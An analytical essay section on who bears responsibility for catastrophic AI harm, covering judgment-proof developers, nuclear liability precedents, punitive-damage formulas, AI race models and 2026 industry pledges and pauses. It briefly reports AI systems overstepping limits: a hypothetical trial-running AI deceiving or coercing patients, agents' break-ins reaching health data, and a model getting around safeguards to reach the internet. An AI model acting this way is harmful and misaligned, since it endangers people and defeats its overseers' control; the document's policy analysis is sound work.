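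The difference in available substitutes gives AI developers a stronger argument against the analogy. DuPont could give up CFCs without leaving the refrigerant business, and it expected to sell the replacements. A company that exists to build the most capable general-purpose model has no obvious replacement to sell. A binding limit would cost it and its customers more, and it would probably resist for longer. But whether a substitute is available depends partly on whether anyone has looked for one. Hamilton told the 1925 conference that men clever enough to discover tetraethyl lead could surely find something equally good and less dangerous, and those men had in fact already found several alternatives.

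## Harm that cannot be undone or compensated

In the familiar corporate cases, tobacco companies paid the states, Ford recalled the Pinto, DuPont settled with residents near Parkersburg, and governments phased out leaded gasoline and CFCs. The payments partly compensated victims, and the prospect of paying deterred other companies from carelessness. Investigators also learned what had gone wrong, so others could avoid it. Compensation, deterrence and learning all work less well as the harm grows, and none of them works after human extinction.

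Corporate hazard precedents still work for most of the harm AI has done so far. Insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI accidents to date, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

### Why the usual remedies fail

Some risks are fair to other people only because whoever takes them will pay for the damage. In 1905 a crew kept a steamship tied to a dock in Duluth during a violent storm, and the ship battered the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court held in 1910 that the crew had acted sensibly but that the ship's owner had to pay for the repairs. A company can't defend a risk in this way if it couldn't pay for the damage that might result.

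Suppose an AI developer worth $500 billion risks causing a disaster that kills a million people. At the $10 million per life that American agencies use, the loss would be $10 trillion. The company could pay at most 5% of that, and probably less, because its shares would lose value after the disaster. The victims would bear the rest. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay the damages it may owe.

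Liability also deters a company less when the damage exceeds what it can pay. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, the expected loss is $100 billion for society but only $5 billion for the company. A $10 billion safeguard that removed the danger would therefore benefit society but lose the company money. Halving the number of deaths would save the company nothing, because it would go bankrupt whether the damage was $5 trillion or $10 trillion. Gabriel Weil makes this point in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. Executives have other reasons to prevent a million deaths, but the financial pressure that made carmakers improve their fuel tanks would be mostly missing.

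These sums are plausible. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Even Anthropic, worth about $1.5 trillion when it sold its shares, could have paid less than a tenth of that.

People can learn from an accident only if someone survives it, and they usually need more than one accident to learn from. Engineers can improve an aircraft after a crash because the other aircraft of that type are still flying. People learn much less from a disaster that happens once a century, and it does far more harm.

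If everyone dies, no court, claimant or investigator will be left. A company that risks extinction therefore can't promise to make amends later, and it has to provide anything it owes people beforehand. Such a company deserves a harsher verdict than the tobacco companies, whose payments came late and brought nobody back but did cover care for people who were still ill.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

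Civilian nuclear power is the nearest corporate precedent, because private companies run plants where one accident could cost more than the whole industry can pay. The US Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which guarantees some compensation but limits how much the industry must provide. The table shows the current arrangement for large reactors, using figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

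| Source of money | Who pays | Most it provides per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | A pool of private insurers | $500 million |
| Contributions after the accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| A 5% surcharge | The same owners | About $0.75 billion |
| Further relief | Congress decides; the Act names no source of funds | No fixed amount |

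The nuclear industry's liability stops at about $16.3 billion. After a severe release of radiation, the plant's owner must give up most of its legal defences, which spares victims a long argument over who was careless. But collecting the full amount would take more than six years, because each reactor's owner has to contribute no more than $24.7 million a year.

The Act's largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that coverage was available by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, well within the insurance for a single site.

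The 2011 Fukushima disaster has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Liability for a similar accident involving three reactors at one American site would be capped at $47.8 billion, about half that amount.

When Congress capped liability for nuclear accidents, it conceded that private companies would not build reactors if they were liable for all the damage from the worst accident, and that someone else would bear any loss above the cap. Critics are right to call the cap a subsidy, because the industry doesn't pay the full cost of the danger. Supporters are also right that victims get an assured source of money, which an ordinary lawsuit might not provide. But Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap limits the payment without reducing the harm. People living near a reactor can't easily insure themselves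 against the remaining loss, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for AI, in which private companies would bear the first layers of loss and the government would cover the excess, as it says the government does for nuclear power. In return, the government could demand better security, more transparency or contributions to a fund. But the Price-Anderson Act commits Congress only to consider further relief after a nuclear accident, so victims of an AI disaster would need a firmer commitment.

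A bankrupt AI developer can already pay victims no more than its assets are worth, so a legal cap on liability need not reduce what they receive. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) therefore recommends a cap well above the value of those assets, together with compulsory insurance. The developer would owe compensation whether or not it had been careless. Trout expects the companies that most underestimate the danger to be among the most successful, and insurance premiums would make them pay for some of that danger before any harm occurs. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect developers, as American nuclear insurers do with their customers, using specialised engineers.

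Nuclear companies also police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island. Trout cites a case in which a utility ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took the warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

The nuclear insurance model is harder to copy for AI, partly because nuclear insurers know roughly what a meltdown involves, whereas *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes even over what counts as an "AI incident". Inspections can also become a formality. Kierans and colleagues cite research showing that Japan's nuclear governance before Fukushima encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, which lets serious problems persist even when the paperwork is in order. Insurance of any kind is useless against extinction, which Trout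 leaves to a separate proposal.

### Damages for a disaster that hasn't happened

Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes that courts charge developers for this risk in advance, by awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents with related causes. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, can't recruit enough patients honestly, and deceives or coerces people into taking a risky drug. Some of them fall ill and sue. The developer would pay for their injuries and also for having risked a catastrophe from the same kind of fault.

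He gives the formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages for one victim are

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company trained or deployed the system. C_P is this victim's injury and C_T is all the harm that courts can compensate. E_P measures how much precautions against the victim's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of such an injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this number across all the injuries.

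Suppose the clinical trial system carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. At $10 million per life, 8 billion deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so the expected loss, N, is $80 billion. If the patients' injuries total $10 million and one patient suffered $1 million of that, she would receive an extra $8 billion, a tenth of N, assuming her injury is as closely related to the catastrophic risk as the average injury.

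An award 8,000 times the size of the injury would face legal trouble, since the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises this problem and three others: accidents related to the catastrophic risk may be hard to find, courts will be bad at estimating how the accidents relate to that risk, and developers may decide that it is safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safeguards. Jurors would also have to estimate N as if they didn't know about the accident, and the experiments on hindsight suggest they would do this poorly.

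A developer worth $500 billion could pay the full charge only if its system's risk of causing extinction were below about one in 160,000. At Hubinger's 10%, the charge would be $8 quadrillion, or 16,000 times the company's value. Weil's proposal would still threaten such a company, since a single related accident could bankrupt it, but it couldn't make the company pay in proportion to the danger.

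The method also depends on smaller accidents happening first. In a post for LawAI, a research institute, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce such warnings. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents while leaving the large danger in place, for instance by training a system not to deceive patients without fixing what caused the deception. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that this is a real problem and replies that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely each injury is related to the catastrophic risk. That is the right answer in principle, but nobody yet knows how to measure the relationship.

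### Making competitors share the bill

Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for it, the others would have to cover the rest, each in proportion to its riskiness. A formula could estimate riskiness from the computing power a company uses, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Nuclear reactor owners already have a similar arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act, as do American insurers, where solvent companies help pay the policyholders of one that fails.

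Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch its competitors and share safety methods. One objection is that a company will take more risks if others have to pay for its mistakes. Friedman replies that competitors would pay only after the responsible company had run out of money, so it would still face ruin. He also notes that companies that go bankrupt already shift part of the cost onto victims, and that competitors are better placed than victims to object.

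But he suggests that the competitors might have to start paying before the company runs out of money, to keep it operating if, for example, it is close to a safety breakthrough. This weakens the reply, because every developer in trouble would claim to be close to one.

Even if they shared the cost, five developers worth $500 billion each could cover at most a quarter of a $10 trillion loss, and a catastrophe caused by one would probably reduce the value of all five. The scheme would be most useful for a disaster large enough to ruin one company but small enough for the industry to pay for. It also depends on courts holding the first company liable, as Friedman acknowledges.

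A company could instead pay before any accident. Trout wants the government to charge a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts about the likely disasters. The fee would encourage caution even without small accidents as warnings, and it could fund safety research. But AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction range from below 1% to above 25%, so the fee would depend heavily on whom the government asked. A fee covering the full expected loss would be $80 billion if the risk were one in a million and $800 trillion if it were 1%. Nobody could pay the larger fee, so it would amount to a ban. Trout notes that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks.

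### When nobody could try again

Scientists have had to decide several times whether an experiment might destroy the world, as with the first atomic bomb test and a particle collider in New York. Neither case involved a company, but both show how people can judge a danger that they can't learn about by trial and error.

Scientists at Los Alamos feared that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction would spread. But very hot air also radiates energy away, so the reaction could spread only if fusion released energy faster than the air lost it.

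Emil Konopinski showed before the July 1945 Trinity test that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), although Enrico Fermi still jokingly took bets on the end of the world. Konopinski wrote up the argument in 1946 with Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, and wherever they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made the danger look worse. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes their result that energy losses always exceeded energy gains, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at extreme temperatures. Reaching those temperatures would have taken far larger bombs than anyone was then planning, and another physical effect would have added to the losses.

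The physicists who tested the atomic bomb relied on physics they understood well. The popular story that they tested it without knowing whether everyone would die is therefore misleading, as *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* argues. Bethe (2020), in an article first published in 1946, wrote that scientists had to examine such dangers in great detail before a test, and could do so without assumptions "going beyond the range of well explored phenomena". AI developers rely mostly on tests and can't yet examine the dangers of their systems in this way.

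The physicists were less careful about how much risk would be acceptable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe exceeded three in a million. Hans Bethe later said that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. If Compton meant it, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths, given the world's population at the time. The public had no say. Yet his limit was more than 30,000 times lower than Hubinger's estimate for AI. Both numbers are personal judgments, but a developer whose staff believe the higher one can't cite Trinity as a precedent for going ahead.

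The other experiment was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to switch on in 1999. Some people feared that it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of strange matter that might convert everything it touched into more of the same and eventually consume the Earth. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, argued that this could happen only if several unlikely things were all true. They also pointed to the Moon, where cosmic rays have produced about 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei without turning it into strange matter. Physicists at CERN used the rate at which stars explode to calculate that the chance of a rapid catastrophe over the collider's ten years was below two in 100 million.

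The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that probability by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The Brookhaven reviewers had described even a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew the phrase and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. He complains that the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original version in April 2003.

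Kent objected that the reviewers had no standard for deciding whether the calculated upper limits on the risk of the collider destroying the Earth were low enough. He did not think this outcome was likely, and he accepted that the true risk might be zero. British rules on nuclear waste capped the chance of killing about five people at one in a million per year. The same standard applied to 6 billion people gives a limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and Kent thought that counting future generations could justify a far lower one.

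Some physicists compared the collider's risk with the chance that an asteroid would wipe out humanity, perhaps one in a billion each year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't justify those deaths by saying that many more people die naturally.

A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ is too strict for AI, because nobody could show that any powerful technology meets it, and AI could save many more lives than a collider. Kent accepts that large benefits might justify a higher limit. His procedural advice is more useful. He wanted people to agree on the acceptable risk beforehand, do the research well before the experiment, and include experts with no stake in the result. Agreeing beforehand matters because a developer that chooses its limit after seeing the test results can always find one that its model passes.

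Brookhaven's review was not independent enough. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), its director picked the panel, which included Frank Wilczek, a physicist who had already called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". CERN's physicists had mixed interests, because a delay at Brookhaven might have helped their laboratory, but CERN was planning similar experiments. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent recommended that some reviewers look only for flaws in the case for safety. A 1% chance that a safety argument is wrong matters a great deal if the Earth depends on it, even though scientists normally ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right.

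These scientists were publicly funded and had no shareholders, but they still judged their own experiments too generously. AI companies stand to lose billions from an unfavourable review, so they have an even greater need for outside reviewers who can say no.

### Whether the harm will come gradually

AI developers can object that this argument assumes a sudden disaster. If AI causes harm gradually, people will notice and have time to sue, regulate and repair the damage, as they did with CFCs. The corporate precedents and their remedies would then fit AI quite well.

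The record so far gives this objection some support. The harms have been limited, and OpenAI paused training after its agents' break-ins in 2026. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, many more small failures should come before a large one.

But small failures help only if somebody notices them in time. OpenAI didn't learn until August that its agent had reached Australian health statistics in June. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may also use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, where regulators can't see them. And the faults that are noticed may not be the most dangerous ones. Weil says of his imaginary clinical trial that people would be lucky the system's fault had come to light so harmlessly, perhaps because the system had narrow goals or understood little about its situation. A more capable system with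 the same fault might give no such warning.

Gradual harm can also be irreversible. Over decades, lead lowered children's IQs, and later rules did not restore what they had lost. The philosopher Atoosa Kassirzadeh argues that AI could also cause an existential catastrophe through an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weaken society until it can't recover from the next shock.

A few years of incidents cannot settle this question, and a developer needs to be very confident of the answer before relying on it. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and there is a 90% chance that any fatal fault would first cause a smaller accident and that people would then fix it. The remaining risk is 1%, or 80 million expected deaths. Early warnings would cut the risk tenfold in this example, but it would still be over 3,000 times Compton's limit. Warnings would also be of little use if the developer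 had already published the model's weights.

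## One firm's share of blame in a race

Investigators could usually tell who had caused the harm in the older cases. Cutter made the polio vaccine that contained live virus, and PFOA from DuPont's plant contaminated the water near Parkersburg. Several companies are now competing to build the most capable AI, and each can say that the danger would be much the same if it weren't involved. Competition alone doesn't distinguish AI developers from cigarette makers, who also had determined competitors. But some AI developers also claim that their presence makes the whole industry safer, which no cigarette maker could plausibly say.

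### Why nobody has to want the disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competitors could cause a disaster that none of them wants. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

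A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than watching a rival win, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the cut costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

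s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 1, using this formula and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

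In this model, more teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely. A higher μ makes it less likely, because cutting corners then helps a team little compared with skill. Surprisingly, the race is safest when nobody knows who is ahead. If everyone knows, the leader's safety level is only its lead over the second team divided by the enmity e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader would accept a 90% chance of disaster.

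The model is highly simplified. Each team makes only one choice and can't reach agreements with the others, and only the winner can cause a disaster. All the teams are equally willing to cut corners, so the model doesn't include a company that is more careful than its rivals.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race in more detail, with three companies dividing their computing power between customers, safety and research. A catastrophe would ruin all three, but each company weighs only its own loss when it speeds up, and it hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early. The companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from another group's scenario and fitted the model to them, so they aren't forecasts. A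 common rule that maximised the companies' joint profits would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. That rule ignores the public's losses, so in this model even entirely selfish companies would do better if something forced all of them to slow down.

Other work disagrees about how strong the pressure to race is. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race however large the catastrophe would be, because it would hit them all no matter who caused it and so does not affect their decision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing does not serve the racer's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

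Even strong competitive pressure explains a company's conduct without excusing it. The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model assign a disaster a payoff of 0 for themselves and give no weight to other people's deaths. A company that gave weight to those deaths would cut fewer corners, so companies can't cite the model as proof that they had no choice.

### The careful company's argument

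The simplest replaceability argument is that a company does no wrong by building a dangerous technology, because others would build it anyway. Amodei makes a stronger case. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. A sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI. A careful company can invent safeguards that its rivals adopt, attract talented staff whom the rivals want to win back, and give the public a detailed account of the risks. It can therefore make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist.

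He calls this a "Race to the Top." For example, he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

If Amodei is right about the facts, this is a good defence. People have much less to complain about if a company's existence lowers their chance of dying than if it endangers them for profit. But he admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is inducing others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks even the best of those practices are badly inadequate, in which case they would not make up for the added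 racing. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

The claim that others would build the technology anyway also needs evidence. It is plainly true of some American competitors, but less clearly true of China's government. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China's government doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears.

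### "Others would do it anyway"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because somebody else would take it if he refused. A hired assassin could give the same excuse, so it can't be valid in every case.

Glover thought the excuse that one person's act makes no difference sometimes worked, but less often than people suppose, because small contributions can add up. In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but each bandit still takes 100 beans, and all the villagers go hungry again. A company that brings dangerous AI forward by a few days could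 likewise be responsible for a real part of the harm, even if nobody could detect its effect.

Derek Parfit took up these problems in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on mistakes in moral mathematics. One mistake is to give each member of a group an equal share of the group's total effect. Suppose four people standing on a platform can lift 100 trapped miners to safety. If a fifth volunteer would take one man's place, and that man could save ten people elsewhere, he should go elsewhere, even though his equal share of the platform rescue would be 25 lives. By the same reasoning, if a careful AI company's presence lowers the total risk, critics shouldn't blame it for a fifth of the remaining danger just because it is one of five developers.

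Another of Parfit's arguments weakens the company's case. He holds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. In his example, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made him worse off, given what the other did, but together they killed him. By the same reasoning, two reckless AI companies can't each excuse themselves by saying that the other would have caused the disaster anyway.

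A careful company belongs to the group that is endangering people if its own systems could still cause a catastrophe after every other company stopped, because all of the companies would then have to stop to remove the danger. If the danger would disappear once the others stopped, the careful company isn't part of that group.

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference they make individually. His main example is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. The city was already burning when many of the bomber crews arrived, so most of them contributed almost nothing to the destruction, yet they took part in it. This principle applies well to an engineer at a reckless AI company who says it would have hired someone else. It applies less well to companies racing each other, because they compete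 instead of pursuing a shared plan. Kutz has a weaker account of harm caused by people who aren't acting together, such as drivers who pollute the same air.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if a certain company stays out of the race. If it joins, its safety work removes one percentage point of risk, but its presence makes the other companies hurry, which adds two. Joining therefore raises the risk to 11%, which adds 80 million expected deaths. The company could truthfully say that its safety research was saving lives and that most of the danger would exist without it, but it should still have stayed out.

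If the company's presence added only half a percentage point, joining would lower the risk to 9.5%. The company would then have a strong but incomplete defence, because its own system might cause the disaster. Someone who believes in a right not to be put at risk could still ask what entitled the company to run it.

These answers differ because of one and a half points of acceleration that nobody can measure directly. Careful companies may also cause more acceleration than they expect. In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two identical companies, 75% with three and 81% with four, and the whole increase comes from each company racing harder. Safety work may also achieve less than expected. If safety research in the model becomes 25% more productive, the risk falls from 75% to 63% when the companies' speed is held fixed, but only to 66% when they can respond, because they race faster. If a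 quarter of the safety benefit in the illustration were lost in the same way, joining would raise the risk to 11.25%.

### Who should check the estimate

The company that most needs to know whether joining the race lowers the risk is badly placed to judge. It gets revenue and investment only if it concludes that joining does lower the risk. It also sees its own safety work every day, while much of the acceleration happens at its competitors, where it is less visible to the company.

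Companies that underestimate the harm they do are also more likely to join the race. Bostrom and fellow philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten well-meaning groups consider starting an AI company, and each company would add one point of risk. Each group makes an honest estimate of its effect, but the estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of two points. Each group then has a 31% chance of wrongly concluding that it would reduce the risk, and the chance that at least one does so is about 97%. The industry's history fits this worry. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to be more careful, but each new company became another competitor.

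Outsiders could check parts of the estimate. If a careful company sets an example, its rivals should adopt its practices soon after and keep them when they become expensive. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its precautions to its models' abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within eight months. This is good evidence for Amodei's argument, although the same outside researchers were urging all three companies to publish such policies.

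Acceleration can also be observed, for example when rivals bring a launch forward or raise their budgets after a competitor's release. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" in response. Anthropic's restraint didn't prevent the race, which supports the view that others would build the technology anyway. But Google's reaction also shows how much one release can speed up competitors, and Anthropic avoided causing that for several months by not releasing Claude.

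The best evidence would be internal documents in which competitors explain why they changed their schedules or safety rules. Before a release, a company could also record how it expects rivals to respond and let an independent group compare that forecast with what happens. Anthropic's own reports can't settle the question. Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" in them (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

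### How courts have divided joint harm

Courts have sometimes had to decide what each company or person owes when several contributed to a danger. Street racing is the most literal parallel. In *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), two men were racing on a Delaware road when one hit another car. The state's supreme court held both liable, even though the second racer's car hit nothing, because each had encouraged the other to drive dangerously. The case doesn't transfer directly to AI developers, who haven't agreed to race and whose work may be very useful, but it does show that not having directly caused the harm isn't always a good defence.

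The drug DES raised a different problem, because few of the affected families could tell which company had made their pills. American doctors prescribed DES to pregnant women from the 1940s until 1971 to prevent miscarriages, and some of their daughters developed cancer or precancerous conditions decades later. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula. Judith Sindell, who had needed surgery for a tumour, sued several of them without knowing whose pills her mother had taken.

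In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that a woman suing over injuries from DES, a drug her mother had taken while pregnant, didn't have to identify which company made the pills. If she sued companies that had together sold a substantial share of the DES, each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it could prove that it hadn't made her mother's pills. A company with 30% of the market would pay $300,000 of a $1 million award. The dissenters objected that companies would be paying for injuries they might not have caused. The majority thought it fairer for careless manufacturers to bear the cost than an innocent plaintiff.

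New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It used each company's share of the national market to measure the risk that company had created for the public, and made a company pay even if it could prove that a particular mother hadn't taken its pills. This comes close to blaming companies for the risk they impose, whoever is hurt.

Dividing blame by market share works for DES because the pills were practically identical, so a company that sold twice as many probably injured about twice as many people. AI companies' sales are a much poorer guide to the danger they create, because a small company could cause a catastrophe with one reckless experiment, and a large one might sell mostly harmless chatbots.

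Climate researchers can now estimate how much each company contributed to a shared harm. In an April 2025 study in *Nature*, Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin simulated the climate with and without the emissions from each large fossil fuel company's products. They estimated that extreme heat linked to 111 such companies cost the world economy $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, and they attributed between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion of that to Chevron. That September, Yann Quilcaille and colleagues examined 213 heatwaves and found that the emissions of 180 fossil fuel and cement producers accounted for about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity since the 19th century.

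Subtracting Chevron's emissions assumes that nobody else would have sold the oil, so these studies don't answer the replaceability argument. Chevron could reply that other producers would have replaced at least some of it. The estimates are a fair measure of what Chevron's products did, but not of what would have happened without the company. An AI company's contribution would be even harder to measure. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, but acceleration has no standard unit, and the effect of a month of it depends on how everyone else reacts.

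Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer who feared that melting glaciers would flood his house, sued the energy company RWE for about 0.5% of the cost of protection, to match its share of historical industrial emissions. In May 2025 the appeal court in Hamm, Germany, rejected his claim because it put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1%. But the judges accepted that a large emitter could in principle owe its share of the cost of preventing harm. An AI company that contributes to a shared danger could similarly owe part of the cost of outside testing or emergency planning before any accident, as well as a share of the liability after one.

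### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, regardless of what competitors did, if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. According to Daily Sabah, the revised guidelines have two columns, one for what Anthropic refuses to do by itself and one for what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't commit to avoiding alone. The change may be sensible if less careful companies would take the lead during a pause. But a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic gave it up before facing that situation. A company that wants rivals to copy its good practices also has to expect them to copy its decision to drop a promise like this.

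In June, Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies released their most powerful models yet and filed to sell shares in the same two weeks.

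In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies said that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the whole frontier. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement is good evidence that people inside the industry see the race much as it appears in the models. But it does not ask anyone to slow down, and some of the signatories have a say in how fast their own companies go.

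Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and that governments then seek agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slowdown.

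Governments didn't take up the offer. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development. The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September calls for controls and audits, but Gan points out that it has no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

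In September, OpenAI alone paused training. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the pause began after a model got around safeguards and reached the internet, and that OpenAI said pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI was still one of the leading companies afterwards, so competition hadn't made stopping impossible.

Anthropic's delay that autumn had no such trigger, by its own account. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that the company had put off the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely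 more than a few months apart. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable.

The delay seems to have been real but partial. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, while smaller research projects continued and made up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The newsletter accepts that there was some delay, because the prospectus had already mentioned one of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. It also says Anthropic kept releasing new versions of its products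 that autumn.

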